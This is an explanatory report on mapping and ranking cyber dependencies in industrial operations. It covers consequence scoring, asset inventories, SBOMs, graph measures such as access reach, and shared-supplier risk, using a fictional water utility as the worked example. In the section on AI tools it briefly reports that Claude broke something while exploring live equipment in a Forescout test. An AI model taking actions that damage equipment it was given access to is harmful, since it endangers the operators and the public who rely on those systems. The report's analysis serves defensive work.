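The weights add up to 14, so the maximum is 70 points. The laboratory's worked example is a real accident at a new power plant. A power interruption knocked out the control system, neither the auxiliary nor the emergency oil pump started, and the steam turbine lost all its lubricating oil as it slowed down. Repairs cost $12 million and lost income came to $30 million. The team scored it 1 for area, 5 for duration, 3 for breadth, 3 for integrity, 1 for safety and 3 for cost. The weighted total is 38 points, or 54% of the maximum.

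If the team knows too little to score a criterion, it can drop that criterion and lower the maximum score to match. Without attack breadth, the turbine accident scores 29 out of 55, or 53%. Freeman and colleagues warn that each dropped criterion makes the score less valid. When team members disagree, they should discuss the outlying scores and record their reasons in writing.

### Two events at the fictional utility

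The fictional water utility can use the same criteria and weights, but megawatts don't apply to it. It measures area as the share of customers without safe water, with over half counting as high, and duration as how long an outcome is lost.

Its team scores two events. The first is a loss of dosing control, in which an attacker takes over the controllers that add disinfectant and staff can no longer trust the equipment or its readings. The second is a loss of billing, in which the cloud billing service is down for two weeks.

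| Criterion (weight) | Loss of dosing control | Loss of billing |
|---|---|---|
| Area affected (3) | 5: every customer gets the water | 0: nobody loses water |
| Duration (3) | 3: three days to flush and retest the pipes | 5: two weeks |
| Attack breadth (3) | 3: the utility needs the integrator's engineers | 1: the supplier restores from a backup |
| System integrity (2) | 5: staff cannot be sure the controllers are clean | 1: staff can check the bills against meter readings |
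| Safety (2) | 5: people could die | 0: none |
| Cost (1) | 3: years to recover financially | 1: some late income |
| Total | 56 of 70 (80%) | 21 of 70 (30%) |

Billing gets 15 of its 21 points from duration, because two weeks without bills counts the same as two weeks without water under that criterion. If the utility counted only days without safe water, billing would score 6 points, or 9%. Dosing scores far higher under either wording, so the choice does not affect which event the team studies further.

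Reading the percentages as amounts of harm is misleading. The utility's damage weights make dosing ten times as important as billing, while these scores make it less than three times as important. The scores are good for sorting events but poor for comparing how much harm they do, so a formula for ranking dependencies should use the damage weights.

### From an event to an attacker's route

Suppose the utility keeps only events that score above 50%. System-of-systems analysis then starts with the dosing equipment and works backwards. The team draws a simple diagram showing that the dosing pumps take commands from PLCs on the controller network, which the monitoring server, the identity service and the integrator can all reach. For each part of the diagram, the team collects manuals, configurations, access lists, contracts and emergency procedures.

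The resulting description also records where each piece of information is kept and who can see it, because an attacker would need the same information. Facts that look harmless separately can be revealing together. It is public knowledge that Siemens makes controllers, and a company that advertises for an engineer with Siemens controller experience has probably revealed that it uses them. The finished description would be very useful to an attacker, so the team has to agree how to protect it before collecting anything. Freeman and colleagues accept this risk because they think not collecting the information is more dangerous.

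In consequence-based targeting, the team plays the attacker. For each plausible scenario, it writes down how the attacker would reach the equipment, what they would do there and when, and what they would need beforehand. Some of those needs are outside the operator's control, such as a manual on the manufacturer's website or a second-hand controller to practise on.

There are usually too many routes to list, so the team looks for the choke points that every plausible route passes through. The laboratory compares the routes to the branches of a tree and the choke points to its trunk. In a case that Oberhaus describes, the laboratory worked with a major natural gas company to find out how an attacker could cut off enough gas to affect power stations. They examined thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the threat to a handful of compressor stations and digital assets.

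At the fictional utility, every route to the dosing pumps passes through the controller network. The team should therefore closely examine everything that can reach that network, including the integrator, even though day-to-day dosing does not depend on it.

The last phase separates protections from mitigations. A protection makes the event impossible to cause by computer alone, while a mitigation helps staff notice an attack, contain it or recover. In the laboratory's example, a PLC controls the pump that fills a tank. A separate float switch that cuts the pump's power when the tank is full would prevent an overflow, whatever the PLC does. The fictional utility could fit dosing pumps that are too small to inject a dangerous amount. The team prefers protections where they are practical. It also considers how difficult each attack would be and whether attackers already use the technique, so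 likelihood comes back into the method here. Senior managers make the final decision.

### Finding the equipment

A team can only draw the diagram if it knows what equipment the operator has. In a 2025 survey of 620 IT and security practitioners, only 42% said their organisation had an asset inventory programme, which keeps a regularly updated list of its systems, hardware and software (IT Brew, *NCSC and CISA offer guidance on how OT can build a ‘definitive record’*, 2025).

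In CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), nine agencies from six countries recommend both a physical inspection and a network survey. Inspecting a pumping station may turn up a controller that is missing from every diagram, while a network survey can find a virtual machine that a physical inspection would miss. The agencies give high priority to recording 14 attributes of each asset, including its manufacturer, model, location, network address, user accounts and the protocols it uses.

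They give only medium priority to the version of a controller's firmware, the software built into the device. This is understandable, since versions are tedious to collect. But staff who know only a controller's model can look up which flaws might affect it, and they need the version to tell which ones do.

Much of the information already exists somewhere in the organisation, according to the NCSC's *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*. It may be in design documents, the controllers' project files or the memories of long-serving engineers. Two kinds of tool can fill the gaps:

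- Passive monitoring tools listen to network traffic and identify the devices that send it. They put no load on the equipment, but they cannot detect a device that stays silent while they listen.
- Active scanning tools send queries to devices and record the answers. They find more, but they can overwhelm old equipment and make it freeze or crash.

The NCSC recommends scanning only with methods that each device's manufacturer has tested, preferably during planned maintenance. Operators should also tell the staff who monitor the network when the scan will run and what it will cover, so that they do not mistake an attacker's scan for the planned one.

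Once the utility has a list, it has to decide which assets matter most, and it should be careful about copying examples. CISA drew up a sample classification for water companies in online sessions with people from the industry, without inspecting a plant. It put chemical dosing systems in the high-criticality group, PLCs in the medium group, and operator workstations in the low group, which needs only basic security.

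This might be reasonable for failures, because a plant can run for a while without a workstation. But it is a bad guide to compromise, because an attacker who controls an operator's workstation may be able to change the dose. CISA itself defines critical assets as those whose failure *or* compromise would do the most harm, and describes the sample as a starting point.

### Finding the software inside

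An equipment inventory might list the utility's monitoring server and the product running on it, but not the logging library inside that product. An SBOM should list the library. In July 2026, CISA and its partners updated the 2021 minimum elements of an SBOM, which now include 17 data fields, ten of them new.

| Fields | What they tell the reader |
|---|---|
| Component name, version and producer | What the component is and who made it |
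| Component identifiers | Standard codes for looking it up in vulnerability databases |
| Component dependency relationship | Which component needs which |
| Component hash value and hash algorithm | A fingerprint of the file, and the method that produced it |
| Component licence | The terms of use |
| SBOM author, signature, timestamp and version | Who made the list, whether anyone has altered it, and which edition it is |
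| SBOM data format name and version, tool name and version | How to read the list, and what software generated it |
| SBOM generation context | Whether the author made it before, during or after the build |

The build turns source code into a program a machine can run. An SBOM made before the build lists the components the developers asked for, which may differ from those that end up in the product. Tools that run during the build can record what goes in. After the build, a tool has to work out the components from the finished program, and it can miss some or get their versions wrong. Analyzing the finished program may still be the only option for an operator with a ten-year-old controller and an unhelpful manufacturer.

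A recipient should be able to conclude from an SBOM that a newly reported flaw does not affect them if the vulnerable component is not listed. This works only if the list is complete, so CISA asks SBOM authors to state whether any missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. Developers sometimes copy code from another project into their own, along with any flaws in it. CISA wants authors to list copied code as a dependency, but they can only do so if they know about it.

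Hosted services are harder to cover with an SBOM. The maker of a cloud billing service may change it many times a week, and CISA expects that a new SBOM for each change could overwhelm both the maker and its customers. Even a perfect SBOM would not show which of the maker's employees can see the utility's customer data. Separate guidance from the G7 countries covers the parts of AI software that the minimum elements leave out.

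### How dependency trees multiply

The 2021 rules required an SBOM to list only top-level dependencies, while the 2026 rules require it to list all dependencies. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) gives an idea of how much difference this makes. It calculates the ratio of transitive to direct dependencies for each of 50 popular projects in ten package ecosystems, the public collections from which developers download components. The table shows six of the ten ecosystems.

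| Ecosystem (language) | Transitive per direct, mean | Transitive per direct, median | Average total packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven (Java) | 24.70 | 4.00 | 80.3 |
| Go Modules (Go) | 4.48 | 1.67 | 34.9 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 4.32 | 0.96 | 83.7 |
| PyPI (Python) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 10.2 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 0.97 | 0.75 | 28.8 |
| CocoaPods (Apple platforms) | 0.32 | 0.00 | 1.2 |

Maven's mean is far above its median because some projects have enormous dependency trees. The most extreme had 198.5 transitive dependencies for each direct one. The median is a better guide to a typical project, and at that ratio a Java product whose developers chose five components would come with 20 more. Still, the ratio was above ten in 28% of the Maven projects. Across all the Maven projects, transitive dependencies made up about 93% of packages, so an SBOM that listed only direct dependencies would leave out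 nearly all of them.

Arafat found no statistically significant link between the numbers of direct and transitive dependencies in Maven. An operator therefore cannot estimate the size of a Java product's dependency tree from the few components its supplier mentions.

The study covers popular open-source packages, whereas an operator buys finished industrial products, which may well contain more dependencies. Its npm counts include tools that developers use only while writing the software, but its Maven counts do not, so the two are not quite comparable. Despite the study's title, the ratio measures how many packages a project pulls in, not how many layers down they are.

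### Recording suppliers and remote access

An SBOM also doesn't list who can log in. Under CISA's inventory guidance, operators record which jobs their vendors and integrators do, but the record deliberately omits access and credentials. Operators therefore need a separate register of remote access. A useful entry would name the supplier, its accounts, the systems those accounts can reach, and the date someone last checked that the supplier still needs that access.

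The NCSC wants operators to document third-party connections early, particularly those that can change a system's configuration or control the process directly. Each connection should have a business case and a regular review. For new connections, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) also asks whether the plant will come to rely on the outside service and so become harder to isolate during an attack, and which senior manager owns the risk.

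The main weakness of such registers is that they miss forgotten connections. Operators tend to compile them from contracts, which may not describe how an engineer actually connects. *Securing Operational Technology*, from Ireland's NCSC, tells operators to include backup routes and vendor connections, as well as any unused or disabled connections that they cannot remove, such as a Wi-Fi adapter built into a machine.

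At the fictional utility, the integrator might have put a mobile modem in a remote pumping station years ago, for emergencies. The engineer who installed it has left, and passive monitoring at the main site would not detect it, so somebody would have to open the cabinet to find it. A register can also miss the suppliers' own suppliers, such as the company whose remote-support software the integrator uses to log in.

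By this stage the utility has a list of dependencies, along with a good idea of where it is likely to be incomplete.

| Dependency | How the utility finds it | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Controller network | Inspection, project files, passive monitoring | Components inside the firmware |
| Monitoring server | Equipment inventory | Its ability to send commands, if the inventory records it only as a monitor |
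| Logging library | SBOM from the server software's maker | The library itself, if the SBOM stops at the top level |
| Identity service | Login settings on each system | Local accounts that bypass the service |
| Integrator's access | Contract, account list, interviews | The modem in the pumping station |
| Billing service | Supplier register | The service's own suppliers |

### Judgement and cost

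Critics can fairly describe the severity score as expert opinion combined by arithmetic. A team that dislikes the result can change the weights, and Freeman and colleagues advise reconsidering them if the scores are too similar. A written record of the reasons makes such changes visible, but it does not make the original judgements correct.

Estimating probabilities, the usual alternative, works badly for attacks. In *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025) explain that engineers often discard scenarios that require several independent failures, because such coincidences are rare. An attacker can cause all of those failures at once. In the turbine accident both oil pumps failed to start, and someone with control of the plant might have been able to cause the same failure.

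A worse problem is that a team can't score an event it hasn't thought of. Wright and colleagues point out that most hazard methods do not tell engineers how to develop scenarios, which makes it hard to be sure the list is complete. CCE gives some prompts but has the same weakness. The laboratory recommends inviting people from outside the team to the last phase, when the team looks for protections. They would probably be at least as useful in the first phase, while the team is still listing events.

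CCE is also expensive to do thoroughly. Oberhaus reports that the programme has received more than $40 million in federal funding since 2018 and carried out more than 35 engagements. That would be over $1 million each, but the money presumably also paid for research and training, so each engagement probably cost less. The participants were top-tier utilities and defence installations, which, unlike a small water company, can spare engineers for months.

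For everyone else, Idaho National Laboratory offers free in-person courses that teach companies to run the process themselves, though participants pay for their own travel. It has also licensed the method to 11 companies. A small utility could probably do a rough version of the first phase in a day or two with its chief engineer and the person who looks after its computers.

The savings are supposed to come later, when the operator can concentrate on a few compressor stations instead of a whole pipeline. This is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from the laboratory's own accounts of its successes. Those accounts do not compare the later security of companies that used CCE with that of similar companies that did not.

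### Keeping the lists current and using them

Inventories go out of date. The NCSC notes that older plants have often drifted away from their original designs, and a list compiled once by a consultant will become inaccurate too. CISA recommends updating the inventory whenever staff add or remove a device, even in an emergency. People are most likely to forget during emergencies, so it helps to compare the list regularly with what passive monitoring finds. A two-year-old list of PLCs may still be mostly right because industrial equipment stays in service for a long time, but a list of software components that old is much less useful because each new version of a product needs a new SBOM.

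The slow pace of change also helps attackers, since a stolen inventory stays accurate for years. Operators should limit who can read the full record and keep a protected copy that staff can reach when the network is down. Keeping no record would probably not hide much from a capable intruder, who can survey the network once inside.

The problem with SBOMs is that organisations collect them and then do nothing with them. CISA concedes that an SBOM is only data until somebody analyses it. Keeping SBOMs on file may satisfy an auditor, but it does little for security. If a program checks them against new vulnerability reports, the operator can find out within minutes which products contain the next vulnerable component like Log4j. A manager can test this by picking a component at random and asking how long it takes to list every system that contains it.

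### What AI tools add to mapping

AI could reduce the labor needed for much of this work. A language model can read manuals, maintenance records and controller programs, draft the block diagram, and point out where a contract conflicts with a network configuration. Small utilities would gain most, because they have the fewest people to do the work by hand. Most of the evidence that AI can map industrial systems comes from attack tests such as Booz Allen's, but the defender's task is similar.

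AI tools do not solve the problem of missing information. If no document mentions the modem in the pumping station, a model that reads only documents will not find it. Models also make mistakes, so an engineer still has to check the diagram against the plant.

An operator should give the model copies of documents and recorded network traffic rather than let an agent explore live equipment, because the agent might break something, as Claude did in the Forescout test. An operator that uploads this material to an AI company gives an outside party a map of its plant, and should add that company to the register.

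## Measuring which dependency matters most

The fictional water utility cannot protect all six dependencies on its list equally well, so it needs to rank them. An engineer could probably rank six from memory, but real operators may have thousands, and people tend to forget the ones that have never caused trouble. Researchers who study public software collections face the same problem with millions of packages, and most of their measures come from the mathematics of networks.

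### Dependencies as a directed graph

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them. In a directed graph every link has a direction, which suits dependencies because they often run one way. The utility's monitoring server depends on the logging library, for example, but not the reverse. The nodes in the utility's graph are the six dependencies and the four outcomes, and an arrow runs from each node to every node that directly depends on it.

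| Dependency | What needs it directly |
|---|---|
| Identity service | Controller network, monitoring server, billing service |
| Controller network | Pumping, dosing |
| Monitoring server | Leak alarms |
| Logging library | Monitoring server |
| Billing service | Billing |
| Integrator | Nothing |

A node's direct dependents are the nodes one arrow away. Its transitive reach is the number of nodes you can get to by following one or more arrows. The identity service has three direct dependents and a transitive reach of seven, which is every node except itself, the logging library and the integrator. The logging library has one direct dependent and a reach of two. Direct dependents are easier to count, but they are a poor guide to the importance of something like Log4j.

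PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, also takes account of who the dependents are. Imagine somebody wandering around the graph against the arrows, from each node to one of the things it needs. At every step they follow a link with probability d, usually 0.85, and otherwise jump to a random node. A node's PageRank is roughly the share of time they spend there:

PR(v) = (1 − d) ÷ N + d × (sum of PR(u) ÷ L(u) over every node u that needs v)

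N is the number of nodes, and L(u) is the number of nodes that u depends on. A node scores highly if many other nodes depend on it, and if those nodes score highly themselves and depend on few others.

In the utility's graph, nothing needs the integrator, so it gets the lowest possible score, set here at 1. The controller network gets 1 plus 0.85 from each of the two outcomes that need it, or 2.70. The monitoring server gets 1.85 and splits what it passes on between the identity service and the library, leaving the library with 1.79. The billing service also gets 1.85, so PageRank puts it level with the monitoring server and slightly above the library, although the utility considers leak alarms three times as important as bills. None of the three measures accounts for damage.

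### What stops when a dependency stops

Failure loss does. It is the share of an operator's outcomes, weighted by damage, that is lost if a dependency stops working:

failure loss = (damage weights of the outcomes that fail) ÷ (damage weights of all outcomes)

The utility's weights are 10 for pumping, 10 for dosing, 3 for leak alarms and 1 for billing, for a total of 24. Assuming that anything stops when it loses an input, the identity service has a failure loss of 24 out of 24, because the controller network, the monitoring server and the billing service all need it. The failure loss is 20 for the controller network, 3 each for the monitoring server and the logging library, 1 for the billing service and 0 for the integrator.

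The assumption that any missing input is fatal is called strict dependency, and it is often wrong, because many systems have substitutes. Niu, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability*, give a rule that covers both cases. A node fails if

m ≥ max(1, ⌈τd⌉)

d is the number of inputs the node started with (not the d in PageRank), m is the number now missing, and the brackets mean "round up". The tolerance τ ranges from 0 to 1. At τ = 0, one missing input causes failure, which is strict dependency. At τ = 1, the node survives until it has lost every input. At τ = ½, a node with four inputs fails when two are missing, and so does a node with three, because 1.5 rounds up to 2. Each node that fails becomes a missing input for the nodes that depend on it, and the calculation continues until nothing else fails. Niu and colleagues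 cut one link at a time and count all outcomes equally. For the utility, removing a dependency cuts all its outgoing links at once, and the outcomes are weighted.

If the utility's staff can run the pumps and dosing equipment by hand, pumping and dosing fail only if both the controller network and the staff are unavailable. Losing the identity service then stops only alarms and billing, so its failure loss drops from 24 to 4. The controller network's failure loss drops from 20 to 0, which moves it from second place to joint last. These figures hold only while the staff can keep this up, perhaps for a few days.

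The example also shows why an operator should set the tolerance τ separately for each node. If τ were 1 everywhere, the monitoring server would count as working without its logging library as long as people could still log in. The server needs both the library and working logins, so its tolerance has to be 0.

The results can be very sensitive to the tolerance chosen. In three families of simulated networks, Niu and colleagues found that raising the tolerance from 0 to ½ cut the average loss to between 6% and 9% of its value at zero tolerance. When they applied the rule to a map of the Rio Grande river system, cutting a link at a tolerance of exactly ½ still caused 96.8% of the zero-tolerance loss on average, but just above ½ it caused less than 0.1%. This is likely because a node where two streams meet has two inputs, so it fails after losing one at a tolerance of ½ but only after losing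 both at any higher tolerance.

An operator who is unsure which substitutes would work can calculate upper and lower bounds on the loss from a broken link. The upper bound counts every outcome that can be reached through the link, and the lower bound counts only those with no other route. If the two numbers are close, knowing which substitutes work would barely change the estimate.

Failure loss counts each lost outcome once, while several older measures can count the same outcome many times. Bioconductor is a collection of 2,030 software packages for biology, of which the researchers treated 1,416 as outcomes. One link in it connects 4 starting packages, which need nothing else, to 342 of those outcomes. Counting pairs of starting package and outcome gives the link a score of 1,368, and counting separate routes gives 221,031. But under strict dependency, breaking the link would cause 342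 outcomes to fail, or 24%. When Niu and colleagues used the measures to pick out the most damaging 5% of links, counting outcomes instead of pairs improved the choice in every simulated network. In the family of networks where counting pairs did worst, counting outcomes raised the result from 36% to 72% of the best possible.

### What an attacker could affect

A graph of what each node needs shows how failure spreads. A compromise spreads through access, so tracing it requires a second graph, with arrows from each node to whatever it can act on. The integrator has no arrows in the first graph, but in the second it has one to the controller network, because its login can change the controllers' programs.

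Access reach is the share of the same outcomes that an attacker could affect after taking control of a dependency. The logging library runs inside the monitoring server with the server's permissions, so someone who controls the library can silence the leak alarms. The server can also send commands to the controllers, which adds pumping and dosing. The library's reach is therefore 3 + 10 + 10, or 23 out of 24. The integrator's reach is 20, assuming the leak alarms use their own sensors. If their readings came through the controllers, an attacker with the integrator's login could falsify them too, and the integrator's reach would be 23.

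| Dependency | Direct dependents | Transitive reach | PageRank (integrator = 1) | Failure loss (of 24) | Access reach (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity service | 3 | 7 | 5.65 | 24 | 24 |
| Controller network | 2 | 2 | 2.70 | 20 | 20 |
| Monitoring server | 1 | 1 | 1.85 | 3 | 23 |
| Logging library | 1 | 2 | 1.79 | 3 | 23 |
| Billing service | 1 | 1 | 1.85 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrator | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 20 |

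Someone using the failure loss column to plan for outages would buy a backup login method and spare controllers, but spend little on the library and nothing on the integrator. An attacker who wants to stop the water could do so through either the library or the integrator, and might prefer them to the identity service, which is probably better protected.

The planner's remedies also do less against an attacker, who can probably compromise an identical spare controller too. Running the pumps by hand limits the damage once staff notice the problem, but until then the attacker can change the dose while the screens look normal. The damage weights reflect the harm of losing an outcome, but poisoned water is worse than no water, so dosing arguably deserves a higher weight in the access reach column than in the failure loss column. The utility would have to decide how much higher.

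Access reach also helps compare changes. If the monitoring server could read from the controllers but not command them, its reach and the library's would both drop from 23 to 3. Replacing the library with a better one would leave the reach at 23.

### How concentrated software dependencies are

In public software collections, the two kinds of arrow mostly coincide, because a package usually runs the code of the packages it needs. A flaw or malicious change can therefore spread the same way as a breakdown, and researchers can learn something about both from one public graph.

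Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, studied 718,750 packages and about two million dependencies in PyPI, the main collection for the Python language. They wanted to know which packages most deserve support. They gave each package a maintenance score from 0 to 10 and defined its impact as

impact = change in maintenance score × number of packages that depend on it, directly or transitively

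Each package counts as one of its own dependents. Impact was calculated twice, once with every score raised to 10 and once with every score lowered to 0. A neglected package with 100,000 dependents and a score of 0 has a large impact in the first case and none in the second, because its score cannot fall further.

In the study, 730 packages, about 0.1% of the collection, accounted for 80% of the modelled impact of improvements and 82% of the modelled impact of decline. None of 10,000 random sets of the same size came close. These shares count a package that relies on 50 others 50 times, much as the Bioconductor example counts pairs, so they don't mean that the 730 packages affect 80% of all Python software. The scenarios are also about maintenance, and a neglected package is not necessarily compromised. But since the number of dependents largely determines the result, a ranking by how far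 malicious code could spread would probably be similarly concentrated in a few packages.

Download counts are easy to look up but are a weak measure of a package's importance to the network. In the PyPI data, the rank correlation between downloads and PageRank was only 0.31, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Automated systems that repeatedly reinstall the same packages inflate the counts. In *Hidden structural risk in software trust networks*, Batnag and Tapang (2026) looked for packages that are important to the network but not popular, and compared them to xz-utils, the little-known compression tool in which someone planted a backdoor in 2024. The packages they found were mostly machine learning infrastructure in PyPI and small utility libraries in npm, the JavaScript collection.

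Known flaws are concentrated too. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,077,946 npm packages and found that 21.6% had at least one known vulnerability, either in the package itself or in its dependencies. Of the 1,515 vulnerabilities in the study, the seven most frequent made up 25% of all cases, and the 23 most frequent made up half. Fixing those 23 would therefore eliminate half of all cases, provided that everyone downstream installed the fixes.

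Different measures can pick out entirely different packages. *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (Ogenrwot, Businge and Arifuzzaman, 2025) compares PageRank with betweenness in Maven Central, the main Java collection. Betweenness takes each pair of other nodes, finds the fraction of the shortest routes between them that pass through a given node, and adds up these fractions. The two top-ten lists do not overlap. Log4j's core package ranks ninth by betweenness, while the PageRank list consists of different versions of an annotation tool and two testing tools. Testing tools rarely end up in the finished product, so a water utility would learn little from the PageRank list.

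Betweenness is good at finding bottlenecks. In the Rio Grande test with full substitution, where a node needs only one surviving input, choosing links by betweenness achieved 74% of the best possible result, while counting downstream outcomes achieved 10%. Counting outcomes did better under strict dependency.

*Defending the Core* (Wang, 2026) measured how removing central packages would affect a sample of 53,481 npm packages, a question that Ogenrwot and colleagues raised in their Maven study but did not test. Removing the 200 packages with the most direct dependents shrank the largest connected group by 37.8%, while removing 200 random packages shrank it by less than 1.5%. A simulated malware outbreak starting from five heavily used packages infected 1,977 packages. With extra protection for the top 1%, or 534 packages, the number fell to 406.

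These numbers are less useful to an operator than they look. Packages belong to the same connected group if links join them in either direction, so two programs that share a library count as connected. The group's size shows how fragmented the network is, but it is a poor measure of how many packages still work. If every package needs all of its dependencies, removing one breaks everything downstream of it, even when the group's size hardly changes. Protection also worked in the simulated outbreak because Wang assumed it would make infection less likely. The sample is small too, as npm has roughly four million packages. Still, the simulation supports the general point that protecting a few well-chosen packages works better than spreading the same effort evenly, which the PyPI study also suggests.

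### Ranking from an incomplete map

All these studies start with an existing graph, but an operator has to build its own and usually knows only part of it. Niu and colleagues tested how much this partial knowledge matters by sampling outcomes and tracing backwards through everything each one needed. An operator that starts from its worst events traces backwards in the same way.

The method needed far less tracing to find where dependencies begin than to rank the links. Across 1,620 simulated networks, tracing an average of 7.24% of the outcomes revealed 90% of the origins, the nodes that need nothing else. Getting a stable ranking of the links by the number of pairs each one connects required tracing 87.7% of the outcomes.

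For example, suppose the utility's team traces only the dosing event. It finds the controller network and, behind it, the identity service, and gives each a failure loss of 10. The true losses are 20 for the controller network and 24 for the identity service. The team has found the right dependencies, but it cannot tell which matters more because it has not looked at pumping, alarms or billing.

Tracing has also missed the logging library, because dosing does not need it. Tracing finds only what a function needs, so the team still has to look separately for anything that has access.

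An operator with an incomplete inventory can overestimate the accuracy of its dependency ranking if it checks the ranking only against that inventory. Niu and colleagues also traced citations backwards from 50 recent research papers. After they had traced 25, their ranking of the links they had found correlated at 0.91 with the full ranking. Across all links, including those they had not found, the correlation was 0.29.

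A small operator can find most of its dependencies by tracing a few outcomes, but should treat their ranking as provisional until it has traced nearly all of its outcomes, which is feasible for a utility with four. The 87.7% figure comes from simulated networks of up to 10,000 nodes, so it is only a rough guide for a company with hundreds of services, which should still expect its first ranking to change.

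### Ready-made scores

Operators do not have to calculate everything themselves, because the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes two scores for open-source projects. The Criticality Score estimates how important a project is, and Scorecard rates how well it follows security practices. People often confuse the two.

OpenSSF's Criticality Score combines ten signals into a number from 0 to 1, using weights listed in the *criticality score* documentation. OpenSSF calculates the score every month for 500,000 projects, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

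| Signals | Weight |
|---|---|
| Number of contributors; mentions of the project in other projects' commit messages | 2 each |
| Age; number of organisations contributing; commits per week; comments per issue | 1 each |
| Recent releases; issues closed; issues updated | 0.5 each |
| Time since the last update | −1 |

Each signal S has a threshold T, and the score is a weighted average:

score = (sum of weight × log(1 + S) ÷ log(1 + max(S, T))) ÷ (sum of weights)

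The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* uses the score to choose which projects to track. Its worked example gives a score of 0.841, but this uses 9.5 as the sum of the weights. They actually sum to 8.5, so the score should be 0.94.

Most of the signals measure how active a project is. Only one, the count of mentions in commit messages (the notes developers attach to their changes), measures how many others rely on it, and OpenSSF itself calls this method "hack-ish". The logarithm also shrinks large differences. If the project in the Linux Foundation's example had a tenth as many mentions, its score would drop by only about 0.04.

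Suppose a library is ten years old and was last updated two years ago. It has ten contributors from two organisations, no recent releases or discussion, and the maximum number of mentions the formula counts. It scores 0.39, while Kubernetes, a large and very active project, scores 0.99, even though the library could easily be the bigger worry for an operator.

Henrik Plate, a researcher at the software security company Endor Labs, found in 2022 that this happens in practice. He looked up the scores of packages that a census had found in working applications at companies and public bodies. The average score was 0.45 and the lowest 0.02, and few of the packages came from the highest-scoring projects. The census was from 2020, so some of the applications were old, but waterworks also run a lot of old software.

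Scorecard gives a project up to 10 points on each of a list of checks, such as whether someone reviews code changes before they are merged. It covers a million projects each week. It is useful for examining a dependency that an operator already knows is important, but it does not measure importance. OpenSSF warns that the overall score does not show which practices a project follows, since different combinations can give the same score. An operator should therefore look at the individual checks.

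Even those need interpreting. The "Maintained" check, which also supplied the maintenance scores in the PyPI study, measures activity over the previous 90 days. Nesbitt (2026), in *showing our work*, points out that some of the packages with the most to gain from better maintenance, according to the study, are finished. These packages score zero, and each has between 90,000 and 200,000 dependents. Nesbitt has an interest in the method because he runs ecosyste.ms, a service that ranks packages by dependents and did well in the study, but he is right that a 90-day window cannot distinguish a finished package from an abandoned one.

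A high Scorecard rating does not mean fewer known flaws either. *AgOSS* (Dudhaiya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) examined 66 open-source projects used in farming, from sensor software to record-keeping platforms. Scorecard ratings rose with the size and activity of a project's community, but they had no association with the number of known vulnerabilities among its dependencies or with the number that attackers had exploited. With 66 projects, the study could have missed a modest effect. It cites an earlier study of npm and PyPI that found a weak link between better ratings and slightly more known vulnerabilities, perhaps because more people look for flaws in active projects.

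### What graph measures leave out

A dependency graph shows where a compromise could spread, but not how hard it would be to achieve. Robinson and colleagues counted a package as affected if a vulnerable version appeared among its dependencies, whether or not it ever ran the vulnerable code. *Hidden Amplifiers* (2026) proposes combining spread and difficulty by multiplying the number of packages that depend on a package by a measure of how central and reachable a particular function is inside it. The risk is zero if either factor is zero, so a complicated function poses no threat to the supply chain if nobody uses its package, and a trivial function for the most part poses none even if everybody does.

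This is sensible for sorting thousands of flaws, but an operator should be careful not to give difficulty too much weight. How hard a flaw is to exploit depends on the attacker's tools, and the Forescout test on WAGO controllers is one sign that AI is changing that. Access reach changes only when somebody changes the system. So it seems better to rank dependencies by access reach, then use difficulty to decide which of those near the top to fix first.

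PageRank also leaves out privileges, so a logging library has the same score whether it runs in a video game or in a server that can open valves. Access reach includes privileges, but only documented ones. It can be too high, for instance if the monitoring server is allowed to close valves but not to change the dose. It can also be too low, because attackers exploit flaws to get beyond the permissions they start with. An attacker on the monitoring server might break into the identity service and reach billing as well.

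The third is private code. Plate notes that counts of dependents include only open-source ones, so a library used mainly inside commercial products looks less important than it is. Public collections usually don't include the software in a PLC or the integrator's login. An operator can use the public rankings mainly to judge the components on its SBOMs, and has to score everything else itself.

Finally, the utility's figures cover only the utility, and leave out any other waterworks that an attacker could reach through the same integrator.

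## Suppliers that many operators share

Suppose the fictional utility's integrator also maintains the controllers of 39 other water utilities. Someone who steals the integrator's login could stop the pumps in all 40 towns. Each utility sees only its own share of this risk, and even if one notices the whole problem, it has little reason to pay to protect the other 39.

### One outage a year on average

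If 100 operators each have a 1% chance of an outage in any year, the expected number of outages is 100 × 0.01 = 1 a year, whatever causes them. The cause does affect how the outages are spread over the years. The table compares operators that fail for unrelated reasons with operators whose outages all come from one shared supplier.

| Cause of outages | Expected outages per year | Years with no outage | What a bad year looks like | Average harm |
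|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unrelated causes | 1 | 37% | 5 or more outages, about once in 290 years | 2 |
| Four suppliers with 25 customers each | 1 | 96% | At least 25 outages, about once in 25 years | 26 |
| One supplier with 100 customers | 1 | 99% | 100 outages, once in 100 years | 100 |

If 100 operators each have a 1% chance of an outage in a given year and the causes are unrelated, the chance that ten or more have one in the same year is below one in ten million. If the outages instead all come from one shared supplier, all 100 operators fail together in 1% of years.

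The last column assumes that harm grows with the square of the number of operators that are out, so two outages at once do four times as much harm as one. The square is only a convenient guess, but there is good reason to expect harm to grow faster than the number of outages, because a town without water can borrow tankers, engineers and spare parts from its neighbours only if they still have water.

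A shared supplier may be more reliable than 100 small operators looking after themselves, which is an argument for sharing. If harm were proportional to the number of outages, any improvement in reliability would make sharing worthwhile. Under the square rule, the supplier would have to fail about once in 5,000 years, instead of once in 100, to do as little harm as the unrelated causes. The case against concentration therefore depends heavily on how much worse simultaneous outages are, which nobody knows precisely.

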